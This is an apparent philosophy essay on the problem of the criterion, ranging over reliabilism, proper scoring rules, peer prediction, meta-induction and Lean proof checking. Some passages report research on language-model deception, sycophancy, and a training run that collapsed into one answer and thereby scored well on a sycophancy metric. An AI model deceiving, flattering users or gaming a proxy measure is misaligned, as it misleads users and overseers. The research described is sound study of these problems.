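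The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records two main criticisms of Amico, besides the complaint that he didn't refute every rival answer. Sharon Ryan objected that he had simply agreed with the sceptic. Amico replied that the sceptic hasn't won, because she can't justify her position to the particularist or the methodist either. But a sceptic who says that there is no acceptable answer may feel that Amico has conceded her point. Cling objected that the problem doesn't require a sceptic, because we hold several beliefs about reasons that are each plausible but inconsistent together. Cling's objection is more serious, because learning that we can't persuade an opponent doesn't remove a contradiction from our own beliefs.

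Epistemic relativists argue that if nobody can justify one criterion over another, then all criteria are equally rational, and which one we use depends on our circumstances. It would follow that a person who trusts a corrupted journal is as rational as one who has noticed the corruption and stopped trusting it. A relativist can say that the journal no longer meets its own community's standards, but not that the community would be wrong to lower those standards to match the journal.

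### Living with the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist forum LessWrong, takes a pragmatic view in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). A person who asks whether to trust her own mind has only that mind to examine the question with. In his view, she should therefore use all of it, including whatever she knows about how minds go wrong, and change whatever looks faulty. Yudkowsky grants that no argument would convert minds that reason like the gambler, but he doesn't think this gives us a reason to reason less well than we can.

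Gordon Worley, another writer in that community, calls the problem of the criterion unsolvable. He thinks that methodism is a form of particularism in which we take a criterion on faith, and that every attempted solution begs the question. In practice, we stop asking for justification when our beliefs work well enough for our purposes. Worley approves, but he worries that pragmatists stop too soon, when it suits them. He recommends continuing to inquire while remembering that the foundations of inquiry are unproven, which he admits is hard.

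Abram Demski, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, replied to Worley that the problem of the criterion is several problems:

- **Answering the sceptic.** If this means finding something certain, people who reason with probabilities don't need to do it.
- **The regress of reasons.** We might want every belief to have a reason, no chain of reasons to run in a circle, and no chain to go on for ever. Nothing can meet all three demands, because together they rule out every one of the options that Sextus listed.
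- **Where knowledge comes from.** This is a question about how people and animals in fact come to be right about things, and we can investigate it like any other.
- **How we ought to manage our beliefs.** Demski regards this as the core question of rationality.

Demski complains that people who treat these problems as one will think that solving one solves them all, or that a proof that one is impossible applies to the rest. He is right about Worley's word "unsolvable". It fits the regress if we insist on all three demands, but it doesn't follow that we can't find out how people come to be right, or that no way of managing beliefs is better than another. Demski also thinks that Yudkowsky's answer to the regress is correct but incomplete, because most readers still won't be able to tell an acceptable circular argument from a bad one.

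Selection pressure makes that gap more serious, though the exchange isn't about it. "It works" is also a proxy criterion. A salesman who sincerely believes in magnesium will probably sell more of it, so the belief works for him whether or not the tablets are effective. Worley answers that our purpose should usually be to predict what we will observe. But the salesman has little reason to predict anything except how many tablets he will sell, and that prediction doesn't help the patient.

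Demski's separation of the problems also helps show what each kind of escape requires. Justifying a criterion without a circle would require satisfying all three demands about reasons, which nobody can do. To correct errors, a person needs evidence whose mistakes don't track those of her criterion, and which people who want her to accept a claim can't arrange in advance. She may have to take that evidence partly on trust. The man who sailed to Puteoli couldn't prove to a sceptic that he wasn't dreaming, but by evening he had a good idea whether he had been right about the crew.

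## Checking a criterion against outcomes

Perhaps we can judge a criterion by its record, as a passenger could judge a ship's crew after fifty voyages to Puteoli. We would track how often claims that met the criterion turned out to be true, and rely on it as long as that rate stayed high.

Reliabilism, a theory of justification, suits this proposal. In the version that *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* uses, a person's belief is justified if it comes from a highly reliable process and she has nothing that defeats it, such as evidence that the process has gone wrong. She doesn't have to know that the process is reliable.

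### A gauge that confirms itself

The American philosopher William Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a sample of perceptual beliefs, count the true ones, and infer that perception is usually right, but checking a belief, such as that there was a dog in the garden, means looking or asking someone who looked. Alston called this epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that anyone who had to defend the premises for long enough would end up appealing to the conclusion, even though it isn't one of the premises.

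Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion, provided that perception is in fact reliable and that justification doesn't require knowing this beforehand. But he objected that the argument doesn't help us choose between sources, because a crystal-ball gazer can also claim that if her ball is reliable, a record compiled by gazing into it will confirm this.

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has never checked it and has no evidence either way. When she sees the needle point to F, she believes that the gauge reads F and that the tank is full, so she notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many days she has a long list of correct readings and no incorrect ones, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her eyesight, the gauge and her habit of generalising from many cases are all reliable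 processes. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she now knows her gauge is reliable, though she has never compared it with anything else. Vogel concluded that reliabilism is wrong.

Roxanne's list would have shown a perfect record even if the needle had been stuck at F. Because that record was certain whether or not the gauge worked, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the list is no evidence that the gauge works. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* discusses the case under the heading of "no-lose epistemology", which fits an investigation that could only have come out in the gauge's favour.

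Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble isn't confined to reliabilism. If any source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, we can use that knowledge to certify the source, as Roxanne did. This is the problem of easy knowledge. We could block it by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But they would have to learn of its reliability from some source, which they would first have to know was reliable, and they would soon run out of sources. This is the problem of the criterion again, so it seems we must either accept easy knowledge or conclude that we know nothing.

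Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Coherentists say that a person comes to know the particular claims and the source's reliability at the same moment, once her beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve points out that Roxanne could then reason exactly as before, and only the moment when her beliefs become knowledge would change. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that common sense tells us directly that our faculties are reliable. That makes knowledge of their reliability even easier to get, much as if we trusted a guru because he told us he was trustworthy. Crispin Wright thinks we are entitled to assume, without any evidence, that our basic sources are reliable, since otherwise we couldn't inquire into anything. A sceptic can grant that the assumption is practical and still deny that we have any reason to think it true.

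Another reply is that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Roxanne fails this condition if a broken gauge would also have convinced her. But the condition seems too strict as a definition of knowledge. Someone who drops a letter into a postbox surely knows that it fell to the bottom, though she would believe this even if it had snagged on the way down.

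Others say the only fault in Roxanne's kind of argument is that it fails to persuade people who already doubt the source. But nobody in the story doubts the gauge, and the reasoning still looks bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, none of the replies is fully satisfactory. Although the condition about what she would have believed fails as a definition, I think it is still worth keeping as a practical test. Before relying on a criterion's record, we can ask what the record would have looked like if the criterion had been bad.

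### What a second instrument adds

Suppose Roxanne's tank holds 50 litres. When the gauge reads half full, she fills up, and the pump's meter shows 25 litres. If a working gauge agrees with the pump 90% of the time and a broken one agrees by luck 15% of the time, one agreement has a likelihood ratio of 6. Three independent agreements have a ratio of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. If she began with even odds, she can then be more than 99% confident that the gauge works.

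Her reasoning is still circular in Alston's sense, because she reads the pump with the same eyes as the gauge and trusts that the pump is accurate. But this time the gauge could have failed the test. This is an improvement only if the pump's errors are unrelated to the gauge's and she tests readings like those she will later rely on. A dishonest seller who knows that buyers check the gauge with a full tank can pass their check with a gauge that works only when the tank is full.

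### Why the Brier score rewards honest forecasts

Many criteria and experts give degrees of confidence, so forecasts of 70% and 99% have to be scored differently. The usual method comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

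Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*. She expects to lose (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*, so

expected loss = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. If she believes 70%, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 50%, and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Most obvious alternatives don't have it. If she lost the unsquared difference between forecast and outcome, she would do best to report 100% whenever her belief was above 50%. Marking schemes that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank also reward guessing.

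The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the loss that remains when the forecaster reports honestly. It is largest when she has no idea what will happen and zero when she is certain, so better information lowers her expected score. An honest forecaster may still know very little. Someone who always says 50% loses 0.25 on every question.

The scoring rule rewards honesty only if a forecaster wants a low score for its own sake. Suppose that twenty forecasters all believe an event is 70% likely, and that a prize goes to whoever has the lowest loss on that single question, with ties broken at random. If all of them are honest, each has a 5% chance of winning. If one reports 100% while the others stay honest, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 70% likely. An employer who keeps only last year's best forecaster creates a similar incentive, so he may keep the boldest rather than the best informed.

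### Forecasts that never resolve, and forecasts that change the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast without an outcome. The migraine patient can find out how many attacks she had while taking magnesium, but not how many she would have had without it. Claims about the remote past or the next century are also hard to check. We could judge a forecaster on the questions whose outcomes we learn and trust her on the rest, but that assumes she is equally good at both. Once forecasters know that only the questions with known outcomes count, they also have a reason to put their effort into those.

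Some forecasters can also improve their scores by influencing the outcome. If a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of dropping out of a trial, an honest forecast earns her a penalty of 0.25. If she persuades him to leave, she can honestly forecast 100% and receive no penalty, but the trial loses a patient.

Publishing a forecast sometimes changes the outcome, and the incentive for honesty can then fail. Suppose a famous analyst forecasts whether a bank will collapse, and customers withdraw their money if she sounds worried. If she reports a probability *r*, the chance of collapse is 0.2 + 0.5*r*, which rises from 20% when she reports 0% to 70% when she reports 100%. Only a report of 40% matches the resulting chance. Substituting 0.2 + 0.5*r* for *p* in the formula for the expected loss gives 0.2 + 0.1*r*. Her expected loss is 0.24 if she reports 40% and 0.20 if she reports 0%, so she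 does better by declaring a collapse impossible, even though she knows the chance is then 20%.

### Who says what happened

Forecasters also need somebody to decide what the outcome was. On Polymarket, an online prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and people read the prices as forecasts. One contract would pay out if Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, sold any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31, but did not disclose the sale until June 1, in a regulatory filing.

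Before anyone noticed the filing, the proposed result was "No". Traders disputed this, and the result was "No" again. Some of the people who settle disputes defended the second "No" because the announcement came after the deadline, though the contract depended on when the sale happened, not when it was announced. Polymarket added a note that confirmation outside the time frame didn't count. Traders disputed the second "No" too, and the question was under final review when Protos reported on it.

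A forecaster who had given a 95% chance of a sale would have a Brier loss of 0.0025 if scored against the sale and 0.9025 if scored against "No". Polymarket's reading is defensible, since a market can't stay open forever in case a document turns up. But anyone who adopted that rule in advance would be asking forecasters to predict what the public will know by a certain date. A good record on such questions is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting what companies do.

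Naming the evidence in advance doesn't remove the difficulty. An earlier Polymarket contract let people bet on whether the American government's cost-cutting department, DOGE, would cancel $3 billion of diversity contracts, and the rules named a website as the evidence. The website showed more than $3 billion, but according to Protos the figure was based on DOGE's own false claims.

Polymarket sends disputes to a service called UMA, where people who hold its digital tokens vote in proportion to their holdings. A *Wall Street Journal* analysis, reprinted as Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes. A financial stake doesn't prove anyone voted dishonestly, and the foundation that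 oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. Only 0.2% of Polymarket's contracts reach a vote. One voter who bet on the disputes he helped to settle argued that people without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

UMA also fines those who vote with the minority, and says this pushes voters toward the correct outcome. But the fine depends only on how the other tokens are cast. Someone who has read Strategy's filing and thinks "Yes" is right should still vote "No" if she wants to avoid the fine and expects most of the other tokens to be cast that way.

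### Scoring reports without an answer key

Economists have looked for better ways to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the organiser treats each person's report as a forecast of what somebody else will report.

Suppose that a remedy has a 50% chance of working, and that each doctor's own observation is right 80% of the time. A doctor who saw it work should think there is a 68% chance that a colleague also saw it work, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A doctor who saw it fail should put that chance at 32%. The organiser therefore converts each doctor's report into a forecast that the colleague will report "it worked", using 68% for "it worked" and 32% for "it failed", and applies the Brier score. If the colleague is honest, a doctor who saw the remedy work expects a penalty of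 about 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for lying.

But if all the doctors agree to report "it worked" whatever they see, each report counts as a 68% forecast of something certain to happen, and each doctor loses only (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10. They therefore do better with uninformative reports than with truthful ones. The organiser also has to know the 68% and 32% figures, which requires knowing what the doctors believed before they saw anything.

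Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the second requirement and reduces the first problem. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Her score has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions. The other, called the information score, is

ln(actual share who gave her answer ÷ typical predicted share),

where "typical" means the geometric mean of the predictions. If 40% of doctors say that magnesium does nothing and the typical prediction was 25%, each of them earns ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47. If 60% say that it works and the typical prediction was 72%, each of those earns about −0.18. An answer pays when it is more common than people expected. Honesty is a good strategy because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. A doctor who believes magnesium does nothing expects more doctors to share this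 view than her colleagues expect, so she also expects her colleagues to underestimate how common it is.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) restate the theorem's assumptions in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Everyone starts from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, though the organiser needn't know those beliefs. Each person's opinion is an independent draw from the true distribution, and people with different opinions draw different conclusions about everyone else's. The group is large, and people try to maximise their scores. Even under these assumptions, the theorem establishes only that honesty is a best response when everyone else is honest.

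If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone earns zero. Coordinating on an empty answer no longer beats telling the truth, but it isn't punished either. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in the limit of a very large group, no shared rule for answering earns a higher information score than honesty. But on a yes-or-no question, a group earns just as much if every member reports the opposite of what they believe. Even when the truth serum works perfectly, it reveals only what people believe, so doctors who share a mistaken belief will honestly report it.

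### What tests on language models found

Prelec and two colleagues later proposed a way to infer facts from opinions: choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, so the method chooses it. The method requires a minority that knows what the majority gets wrong.

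Researchers have tried related ideas on language models. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that favouring surprisingly likely answers raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. One would expect the approach to do well on such questions.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test. They asked five openly available models the same yes-or-no questions 25 times each and combined the answers by several methods, including majority vote, stated confidence and Prelec's surprise rule. No method consistently beat a single answer. Choosing the opposite of the surprise rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time on a small set of expert-level questions, but no better than chance on other sets. Reversing a reliably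 wrong rule would make it as useful as a reliably right one, but someone has to know some of the correct answers to tell whether to reverse it. The same problem arose with the three reviewers in the last section, whose rates of agreement were consistent with the first reviewer being right either 90% or 10% of the time.

The models tended to make the same mistakes, so polling them didn't cancel the errors out. Some pairs even gave correlated answers when asked to pick a letter after reading a string of random characters, where no knowledge could guide the choice. Repeated answers from one model aren't necessarily independent either. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), three further answers from the same model all supported the original mistake in four of the nine audited errors for one model and two of the eight for another.

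Peer prediction has done better as a defence against deception. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second, possibly much weaker, model predict a third model's answer. They trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model was about sixty times smaller than the one being trained. When small models judged answers directly instead, they did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. But only one of the four models that supplied the training answers had instructions to deceive, so the honest ones could expose it. The theorems also cover only a participant who deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

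Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train small models against sycophancy, the habit of adopting whatever opinion the user expresses. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the same model, treated these as the crowd, and trained the model toward the answers that scored best. In their main model, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the other four models changed little on the same test. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they warn that a model with false beliefs would keep them.

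In two of the researchers' training runs, the model collapsed into giving the same answer to every question. Because its answer never changed under pressure, it scored well on the measure of sycophancy they were using to choose the best version. They could detect the collapse only by measuring accuracy, which required an answer key.

### Following whichever method has done best

We might also use outcomes as a guide without first deciding which criterion to trust. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends this approach, called meta-induction, in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). A meta-inductivist looks at every prediction method available to her, including the ones she thinks are silly, and gives more weight to those that have done better so far.

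One version works like this. Each of *m* methods starts with a weight of 1. In every round, she forecasts the weighted average of their forecasts. When the outcome arrives, each method suffers a loss between 0 and 1, such as its Brier loss, and she multiplies its weight by *e*^(−*η* × loss), where *η* (eta) is a positive number that sets how quickly she reacts. After *n* rounds, her total loss exceeds that of the best single method by at most

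√((*n*/2) ln *m*).

The proof follows the total of all the weights, which starts at *m*. If the best method has lost *B* altogether, its own weight is *e*^(−*ηB*), so the total can't be smaller than that. But the total also shrinks whenever she does badly, because her average forecast can only do badly if methods with a lot of weight do. A standard inequality shows that if she has lost *L* altogether, the total is at most *m* × *e*^(−*ηL* + *nη*²/8). Putting the two limits together gives

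*L* − *B* ≤ (ln *m*)/*η* + *nη*/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *m* / *n*), which gives the bound. The argument requires that the loss of an average forecast never exceed the average loss of the individual forecasts, which is true of the Brier score.

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(500 × ln 10), or about 34 units of loss, which is 0.034 a round. The best setting for *η* is about 0.14, so each extra unit of loss cuts a method's weight by about 13%. Even with a million methods, the bound is only about 83 units, or 0.083 a round. With more rounds, the excess per round approaches zero.

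The bound does not assume that the future resembles the past. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chose to make her predictions fail. Schurz therefore thinks that it avoids the circularity in the usual defence of induction. He argues that mathematics alone shows it is reasonable to weight methods by their success, and that inductive methods currently deserve the most weight because they have so far been more successful than crystal balls. A gambler who expects his luck to turn because he keeps losing can use the same procedure, and it will lead him to stop relying on his own predictions.

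Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2020), thinks, with qualifications, that Schurz comes remarkably close to success. The argument assumes that there is such a thing as the inductive method and that it has done better so far. It also justifies relying on induction only for now, not in general. Both steps need a correct record of past outcomes, so whoever decides what happened also controls the weights.

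The bound gives some protection against selection pressure, since a method that builds up a good record and then starts to mislead will lose its weight. But it limits only the total loss, and some rounds matter far more than others. Suppose a financial adviser gives excellent advice on 999 small decisions so that he can cheat his client on the thousandth. If the last decision counts as one unit and each of the others as a thousandth, the client can't lose more than about two units, so a guarantee that her excess loss will stay below 34 units is useless to her. The bound also compares her loss with what each method would have lost on the outcomes that actually occurred. When forecasts change outcomes, as with the bank, following one method from the start might have produced different outcomes.

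Most importantly, meta-induction is guaranteed only to come close to the best method *available*. Suppose the migraine patient follows ten advisers who all rely on the same misleading leaflet, and the best of them has an average Brier loss of 0.40. Meta-induction guarantees her an average loss of at most about 0.434, while someone who said 50% every time would lose 0.25. She can add that person to the pool, which lowers the guarantee to about 0.285, but this means only that she won't do much worse than someone who knows nothing about migraine. She can't make the pool complete either, because Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument (discussed in the next section) shows that no mechanical method can learn every computable pattern. If every method she can consult is bad, she can follow the procedure perfectly and still be wrong about most of what she wanted to know.

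## Formal proof and the limits of mechanical tests of truth

People can check a mathematical proof by seeing whether each step follows from earlier ones under an agreed rule, without waiting for an outcome or voting on what happened. Proof is therefore the strongest candidate for a criterion that people can't game, and computers can now do the checking.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning. The best-known today is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Suppose someone wants Lean to check that the square of an even number is even.

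1. She defines her terms. A whole number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*.
2. She states the theorem: for every whole number *n*, if *n* is even, then *n* × *n* is even.
3. She writes a proof, or a program writes one for her. Since *n* is even, *n* = *k* + *k* for some *k*. So *n* × *n* = *n* × (*k* + *k*) = *nk* + *nk*, which has the required form.
4. A small part of Lean called the kernel goes through the proof. It checks that a fixed list of rules permits each step, given the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

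The kernel's verdict doesn't depend on where a proof came from, so an AI system can make a million attempts and submit the one that passes. This kind of search made statistical significance unreliable as a criterion. If a false claim has a chance *q* of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. If the checker is correct and the axioms are true, *q* is zero, because each rule leads only from truths to truths and so every line of an accepted proof is true. The chance that a false claim passes is then zero for any number of attempts.

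The argument requires *q* to be exactly zero. Suppose a bug in the checker lets one false proof in a billion through. A mathematician who makes 1,000 attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the bug, but a program that makes ten billion is almost certain to hit it. Under the usual rules of logic, anyone who can prove a contradiction can prove any statement. A bug that human mathematicians would almost never hit could therefore matter a great deal once a company trains an AI system to produce proofs that pass.

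### The axioms and the code

Axioms that seemed sound have turned out to be contradictory before. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the German logician Gottlob Frege that he had derived a contradiction from one of the principles on which Frege was trying to found arithmetic. Lean's axioms are closely related to those of the set theory that most mathematicians accept, in which nobody has found a contradiction in about a century. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A consistency proof from stronger axioms would reassure only people who already trust those axioms. Mathematicians accept their axioms partly because they look right and partly because they imply the mathematics that people already believed, which is another example of reflective equilibrium.

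The checker is software, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs. The remedy is to write more versions of the kernel in other programming languages, since two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

The largest test of this remedy so far came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and it was written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy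 of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the library's 175,187 modules had all compiled by November 22, although a few extra checks were still running.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Such a proof can show that the code follows Lean's rules, but by Gödel's theorem, it can't show that the rules never lead to a contradiction without assuming something that Lean's own axioms can't prove. So some trust is still needed, but anyone who doubts the Riemann proof on these grounds has to doubt either several separately written programs or the axioms behind most of modern mathematics.

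### Whether the formal statement means what its author meant

The kernel checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one the author intended. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Whether an odd number can be perfect is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose a translator forgets the words "other than itself". Every number *n* above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and *n*, so the sum of its divisors is at least *n* + 1 and never equals *n*. Lean would then accept a very short proof that no odd number above 1 is perfect, and the proof would be valid, but it would establish a different and trivial statement.

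Anyone who tried the faulty definition on a familiar case such as 6 would notice the mistake, because 6 would no longer be perfect (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12). Using a known example to correct a rule in this way is an instance of particularism. It works less well for definitions so abstract that nobody has a familiar case to try.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook that defines a number as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. For the equation *x* + *y* = *n* there is no such number, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solves it. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles without errors, and Lean then verifies claims about a number that doesn't exist.

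Such mistakes are more worrying than random ones because the usual way of translating mathematics with AI selects for some of them. The system proposes a translation, checks whether Lean accepts it, and revises it until Lean does. It keeps revising if an error makes a claim unprovable, but stops if an error makes the claim easier to prove, because Lean accepts the proof. The kernel's false acceptance rate can therefore be zero for formal statements but high for the original claims in ordinary language.

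How accurately AI translates mathematics into formal language depends on the system. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model translated about 25% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Models have improved enormously since then, but experts soon objected when Meta announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote one reader who looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another reported that in the algebraic geometry book, the system had proved only what Lean's library already contained. Each reader looked at a single book, so their remarks don't give an error rate for the whole project. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mainly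 with other AI systems.

People make the same kind of mistake. In May 2025 Mauro González announced, in *MENTA v6*, a "full" formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, verified without "sorry", the word Lean users write to mark a gap in a proof. Within five minutes another user quoted a line of the code that labelled the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, as a stub.

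Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because other people had already written the statement, so he couldn't adjust it to suit what he was able to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools later confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement was also short enough for experts to read, even though the proof wasn't.

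### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

A faithful statement still doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. The model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the certificate might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

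Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much bigger case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published a long paper and a Lean version of the proof. One estimate in the paper controls a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

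If Hansen is right, the announced theorem is as well supported as a theorem can be. But a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate for her own work relies on something no machine has checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written by a model it hadn't released. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, so readers could compare results with and without one from the same model.

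A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

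We can't infer the error rate from three withdrawals in a day, because it depends partly on how many problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. Suppose, for illustration, that the model truly solved 350 and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 wrong proofs would join the 350 right ones, so more than 9% of the apparent successes would be false. If it had tried 40,000 problems and solved the same 350, more than half of the apparent successes would be false. The number of failures makes no difference for results with a faithful statement and a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, and he has a strong statistical argument when it comes to results without Lean proofs.

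Outsiders have checked only parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks from the *Financial Times*, adds that the proof was still unchecked.

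OpenAI's staff can't reliably judge such proofs by reading them either. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, reports that the company first thought one of its model's proofs was probably correct but later concluded that it was wrong. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have given readers a better reason to trust what they saw, and would only have delayed the announcement of the others.

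Even a perfect test of truth can be a proxy for another goal. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, that describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". Counting verified theorems could lead mathematicians away from that goal even if every theorem were true.

### Truths that a sound test must miss

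Work by Gödel, Alan Turing and Alfred Tarski in the 1930s shows that no program can settle every mathematical question without error, or even every question about whole numbers.

Suppose someone has a mechanical test, which is a program that reads statements of arithmetic and accepts some of them. Statements about what programs do can be translated into arithmetic, so the test also covers claims such as "this program never stops". Now write a program *G* that runs the test on the statement "*G* never stops". If the test accepts the statement, *G* stops, and otherwise *G* runs for ever. (A standard trick lets a program contain a description of itself.)

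- If the test accepts the statement, *G* stops, so the test has accepted a falsehood.
- If the test doesn't accept it, *G* never stops, so the statement is true and the test has missed it.

A test that accepts only true statements cannot accept "*G* never stops", even though it is true. A test that accepts or rejects every statement gets this one wrong either way. We can add "*G* never stops" to the axioms, but the enlarged test has the same problem with a new *G*.

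Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to build a statement that is true exactly when it is not true. The result covers even formulas that no program can evaluate, so the obstacle isn't only a lack of computing power.

These theorems limit which truths a proof checker can confirm, but they don't make any accepted theorem less certain. Most open problems are open because they are hard, and nobody knows how many can't be settled from the usual axioms. Anyone who treats the lack of a proof as evidence of falsehood will still reject some truths, no matter how long they search for a proof.

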